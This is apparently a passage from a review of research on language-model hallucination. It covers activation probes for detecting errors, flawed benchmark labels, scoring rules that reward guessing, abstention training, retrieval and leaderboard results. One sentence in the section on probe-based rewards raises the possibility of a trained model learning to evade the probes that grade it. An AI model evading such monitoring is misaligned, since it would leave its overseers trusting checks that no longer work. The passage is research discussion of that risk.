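*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. The best method based on the model's output probabilities scored 0.75.

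That works for short answers with one fact to check. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, wanted to catch invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They had models write long, detailed answers, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each entity as supported or not. Every token inherits its entity's label, so the probe can give a running score. They also trained a stronger version with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to the model itself. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

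| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The MATH result is surprising, because the probes had seen only labels for entities. The labels themselves are noisy, though. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in Wikipedia text, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probes also target entities, so they may miss a sentence like "Edison invented the telephone", where both entities are real and only the relation is false. And an AUROC of 0.90 is less impressive in use than it sounds. On long answers, a threshold that raises false alarms on 10% of correct entities catches only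 about 70% of the invented ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for deployment. (Developers can also use such probes as training signals, as in *Features as Rewards* (2026).)

Some 2026 results are higher still. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probe scores of at least 0.997 on one question-answering benchmark and 0.904–0.925 on TruthfulQA. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reached 0.952 on paired examples with logistic regression, which matched or beat twelve more complex designs. Most of the signal lay along a single direction, the difference between the two classes' average activations, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance.

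A checker may not need the activations. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, point out that studies often compare probes with weak alternatives. When they added activations to a strong detector that combined the available output-side signals, AUROC rose by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, simple output confidence beat the probes in every model above 410 million. Obeso and colleagues found that probes did better on long answers, but they compared them with single uncertainty measures, not a combination. The clearest advantage of probes is speed, since they can flag a likely error before the model starts writing.

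### Scores that depend on the scoring

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many used ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and treated low overlap as a hallucination, so correct but wordy answers were mislabelled. Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, asked people to check 200 answers, deliberately including many where ROUGE and a GPT-4o mini judge disagreed. People agreed with 40% of the hallucination labels from ROUGE and 74% of those from the GPT-4o mini judge.

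Janiak and colleagues then rescored existing detectors with the judge's labels. In the worst case, the AUROC of perplexity (a measure of how improbable a model finds its own words) fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They report a 45.9% drop, but that is relative to the new score; relative to the old score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy changed less, averaging 0.760 for a Llama model, almost unchanged, and 0.712 for a Mistral model, down from 0.782. In a related test, the average length of a model's answers scored 0.72 and 0.71 for the same two models, close to semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73. These labels are also flawed because they count refusals as hallucinations.

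Detector scores are hard to compare across benchmarks, even with better labels. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested 22 detectors on 12 models. On HaluBench, supervised probes scored up to 0.91, while every method that works without labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to supplied documents, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Yet *SIRIN* (2026) reports RAGTruth scores of 0.77–0.88 for probes and 0.92–0.94 for a small language model fine-tuned as a judge. The two papers used different models and procedures, and the gap between their results is so large that a detector's score in one paper is a poor guide to how it would do in another setting.

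### Does the model know?

If a probe can tell that an answer is wrong, that may not mean the model knew it was wrong. The distinction matters for research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to make models report what they internally represent, even when their normal output would differ. Success would make models more honest in the sense of the first section, though not necessarily more truthful.

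The best evidence for hidden knowledge comes from an experiment by Orgad and colleagues. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. For some kinds of error, such as questions the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. A probe that had only learned to recognise hard questions could not do this, because all 30 answers respond to the same question. So the model's activations contain information about which answer is right that its usual answer does not reflect.

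But this information may not be a general signal of truth. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually beat chance but rarely beat the model's output probabilities. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Other studies found better transfer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on exam-style questions than probes trained on those questions. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain text kept AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 when the same kind of statement appeared in a chat format. The paper warns, however, that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

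A probe trained on truthful answers could have learned to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same in those cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work that separated them by fine-tuning a model to answer untruthfully in some contexts. Probes on the middle layers usually still detected the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output. *Not One Belief* (2026) studied dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept, which looks more like commitment to an answer than knowledge of the truth.

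Finding the signal also does not give a way to fix the error. *Detection Without Correction* reports that pushing activations along the probe's direction did not correct hallucinations in any of the seven models tested. The general claim that "the model knows it is wrong" is therefore too strong. Models often carry usable signs that an answer is unreliable, and sometimes signs of which answer is better, but a learned falsehood may leave neither. Predicting from activations whether an error was one the model consistently repeated was among the hardest tasks for Orgad and colleagues' probes, with AUROCs of 0.59–0.67.

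### When is detection possible at all?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask what a detector could achieve with unlimited time and computing power. In their setting, the true statements form a set $K$ from a known list of candidate sets, and the model's possible outputs form a set $G$. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. The detector receives true statements one at a time, can check whether the model would output a given statement, and gives a verdict at each step on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its verdicts are correct from some step onwards.

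They prove that a detector which sees only true statements can succeed exactly when it is possible to work out from such statements which world is the real one. For most lists of worlds, it is not. Suppose the true statements are either the first $n$ in some numbered list, for an unknown $n$, or all of them, and the model outputs every statement. An adversary can keep repeating the first five until the detector decides that the model hallucinates, as it eventually must in case only those five are true. The adversary then adds the sixth and repeats the process, and so on forever. In the end every statement is true, but the detector has wrongly accused the model infinitely many times. (Karbasi and colleagues' own example, in which world $i$ consists of the multiples of $i$, does not work. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals $i$, which identifies the world.)

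Detection becomes possible when the detector is also given false statements labelled as false. If it eventually sees every possible statement, marked true or false, it can raise an alarm when it reaches a false one that the model would output. It will eventually reach such a statement if one exists, and otherwise it will never raise an alarm. This method works for any countable list of worlds.

Both theorems concern judging a whole model, with no time limit, so they have little bearing on any particular answer. The negative theorem rules out guaranteed success in the worst case, which does not conflict with semantic entropy beating chance on many questions without using labels. The positive theorem requires correct labels for every statement, whereas real detectors learn from a limited sample. According to *Mycelium* (2026), a review of detection research, more supervision often improves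 accuracy on data like the training set but makes a detector transfer less well to other models and domains.

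## What reduces hallucination, and by how much?

Spotting a doubtful answer helps only if the model, or the system around it, then withholds, checks or corrects it. Doing so usually loses some correct answers too. A method's value therefore depends on both the errors it avoids and the correct answers it loses, but most tests count only the lost answers.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a model with a 20% chance of correctly guessing what PGGB stands for earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that because developers choose between models and training methods partly on such scores, they end up favoring guessing even though they have techniques that reduce it.

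"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten evaluations used by four influential leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its scoring might still give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

Comparing models by accuracy alone can also be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them.

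The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns on average

$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is more than the 0 points for abstaining when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 therefore makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. An examiner can get the same effect by giving $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for an error. (Subtract $t$ from every score, divide by $1-t$, and the two schemes are identical.)

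If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model can't reliably adjust how cautiously it answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question.

### What happens when the question states the penalty

They tested the idea by asking which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. In this method, a model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

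With no rubric in the question, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42 when it used this method, while its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. That second score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so errors must have fallen from about 44% of questions to 14%. The error figures below come from the same subtraction:

| Model | Correct, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Correct, told to always guess | Score, told the penalty is 1 |
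|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With this method, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 7 fewer correct ones. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models. The remaining errors are presumably mostly ones the model made twice, which semantic entropy also fails to detect.

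With an open rubric, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. Abstaining is pointless when the penalty is zero, so in that case the researchers used a slightly different method and had the model pick the better of its two answers. A system can only switch between the two methods if it knows the penalty, which is the argument for stating it.

Stating the rubric also changed the models' behaviour without any extra method. Mentioning the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1. When the instructions said to guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions and beat o4-mini by 21.8% to 20.2%. But the models were still badly overconfident. Without the consistency check, all four frontier models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

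Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a chatbot. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a stated threshold, but not whether it would use a sensible one when none is given. A test with hidden, context-specific penalties could measure that, but its designers would first have to decide how much worse it is to invent an elevator's capacity limit than to invent the meaning of an acronym. The scheme also has no place for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1932".

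### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this on two small open models and four question-answering benchmarks.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce correct answers. Since every training question comes with an answer, the model also learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. R-Tuning is meant to prevent this by changing some of the target answers. In the version that Wei and colleagues tested, the model attempts each training question 256 times, and if no attempt is correct, the target becomes "I don't know".

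TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is −0.5, so training encourages the abstention and discourages the error. If abstentions also scored −1, both answers would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the difference. By the formula above, the three-way reward makes guessing worthwhile at 50% confidence.

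These averages are for Llama 3.1 8B. Wei and colleagues call the share of wrong answers the hallucination rate. "With retrieval" means the model also received documents related to the question.

| Method | Wrong | Correct | Wrong, with retrieval | Correct, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 24.8% | 58.9% | 41.1% |
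| R-Tuning | 33.5% | 19.9% | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on accuracy only | 63.3% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% |
| TruthRL | 20.5% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 44.4% |

Without retrieval, R-Tuning cut both errors and correct answers by more than a third. The loss of correct answers was greater for the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, where they fell from 22.7% to 9.8% while errors fell from 61.4% to 11.3%.

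TruthRL loses little accuracy by comparison, about one point for Llama without retrieval, which means that nearly all the errors it removed became abstentions. A fairer comparison is with the same kind of training aimed only at accuracy, relative to which TruthRL loses 5.7 points of accuracy without retrieval and 7.8 with it. That is still worthwhile for most purposes, since errors fall by 43 and 29 points respectively. It is less clear from these experiments whether the result carries over to much larger models. The reward also requires training questions with known answers, which makes it harder to use for long, open-ended text.

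### Looking things up

Retrieval finds relevant documents and puts them in the model's context, so the model can answer from them instead of from memory. Web search does the same with live pages. Both methods supply facts the model never learned. Xu and colleagues concede that their inevitability theorem does not cover models with this kind of help.

Retrieval does not always reduce errors. In the table above, retrieved documents raised the untrained Llama model's accuracy by 5.6 points, but its errors also rose by one point because it abstained less often. With documents, Qwen's errors fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. Retrieved documents can also be irrelevant or wrong.

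Search now solves most of the problem for short questions with a single answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong. The paper introduces a harder test built from 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every prompt outside programming relies on the model citing its sources.

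The judge then finds the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference fails or if the source does not support what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but says the benchmark includes time-sensitive knowledge, when it requires answers that do not change over time. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and a single one fails the whole response.

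Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. With search, however, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions (33.5% to 35.6%), and Opus did slightly worse on programming (25.7% to 29.0%).

Search reduces reference failures more than it reduces unsupported claims about the references. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of its claims with unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. Opus's share of claims with unsupported content fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. These rates are approximate because the judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of content decisions in a small check of about 120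 claims.

### Correcting answers from the inside

*Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probes to train a model to hallucinate less in long answers. One probe finds factual claims and another estimates whether each is hallucinated. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes grade the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses those grades as rewards. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for most of the training run, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large model with web search.

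Gemma 3 12B hallucinated 58% less with the whole system, which ran the probes and chose the best of 32 candidate responses for each alarm. The trained model alone hallucinated only 10% less. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more reliable, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13.

The answers lost little content. The trained model alone made 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, and the version with inserted corrections made 59.1. However, the probes detected only 56% of hallucinations at test time, and the model mishandled 42% of those. Goodfire used the same grading system, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label the training data and judge the results, so any systematic errors in it could affect both, although the researchers also audited labels by hand. A model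 trained this way might also learn to evade the probes. To make that harder, Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and it found no sign of evasion in the trained model.

Older methods intervene while the model generates an answer, without changing its weights. Some change decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into words. A related method samples many answers and returns the most common one, which may be "I don't know". Wei and colleagues found that this reduced errors in Llama before any extra training, but it requires generating many answers to each question. Other methods push the model's activations in a direction associated with truth, an approach that failed in *Detection Without Correction*.

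In mathematics and some areas of software, a formal proof checker removes the need to trust the model's reasoning. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step, so an invented step makes the proof fail instead of misleading the reader. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. The method also can't verify facts about the world, such as a person's birthday.

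### Where the leading models stand

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that scores abstentions and errors differently. Models answer questions on 42 topics without tools. If $C$ is the percentage correct, $I$ the percentage incorrect, and $P$ and $N$ the percentages with partial answers and no attempt, then

$$\text{net score} = C - I \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{I}{I + P + N}$$

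The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. A model that gets 60% of questions right and 20% wrong has a rate of 50%, while one that gets 20% right and 20% wrong has a rate of 25%. The second model's rate is lower even though it makes just as many errors and gives a third as many correct answers.

In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered roughly 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and abstained or gave partial answers on the remaining 37% or so. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of questions and had a hallucination rate of about 69%.

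Which of these models is better depends on the penalty for an error. Fable 5.1 would score higher with a penalty below about half a point, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher with a larger one. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so it could not have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

Leaderboards have also started to adopt the kind of scoring Kalai and colleagues want. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's main index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. With those weights, an extra guess would raise the score of a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results only if the guess had more than about a 58% chance of being right.

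Scores from the current version of the benchmark are not comparable with earlier ones. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. These changes lowered most models' scores.

Scores on version 1 of the benchmark rose a lot. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced it, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they were wrong almost as often as they were right. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% accuracy and a 72.6% hallucination rate for Fable 5.1, which works out to a net score of about 43.

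At least for Anthropic's models, that improvement came from more correct answers rather than less guessing. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader at launch, had a hallucination rate of 48%. Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5, but it also guessed more on questions it couldn't answer correctly, and its net score did not improve. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher overall than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models show that a developer can choose to make its models guess less.

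Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the task. Fan and colleagues note that rates for the GPT-5 family can be as low as about 1% on LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics, even without web browsing. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning but no search had a rate of 64.8%. HalluHard is harsher partly because it counts a true claim with a bad citation as a hallucination, so it measures faithfulness to sources as well as factuality. Its results cover models available by early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

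In domains that require citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, hallucination rates fell, apparently because follow-up questions were narrower.

More reasoning reduced hallucination in some models, but not reliably. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high effort. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every level, and DeepSeek's reasoning model was no better overall than its ordinary one. One possible reason is that models write longer answers with more claims when they reason more, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

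Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and some about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. The researchers suspect that the training data contains just enough about an obscure paper to prompt a guess, but nothing about an invented one.
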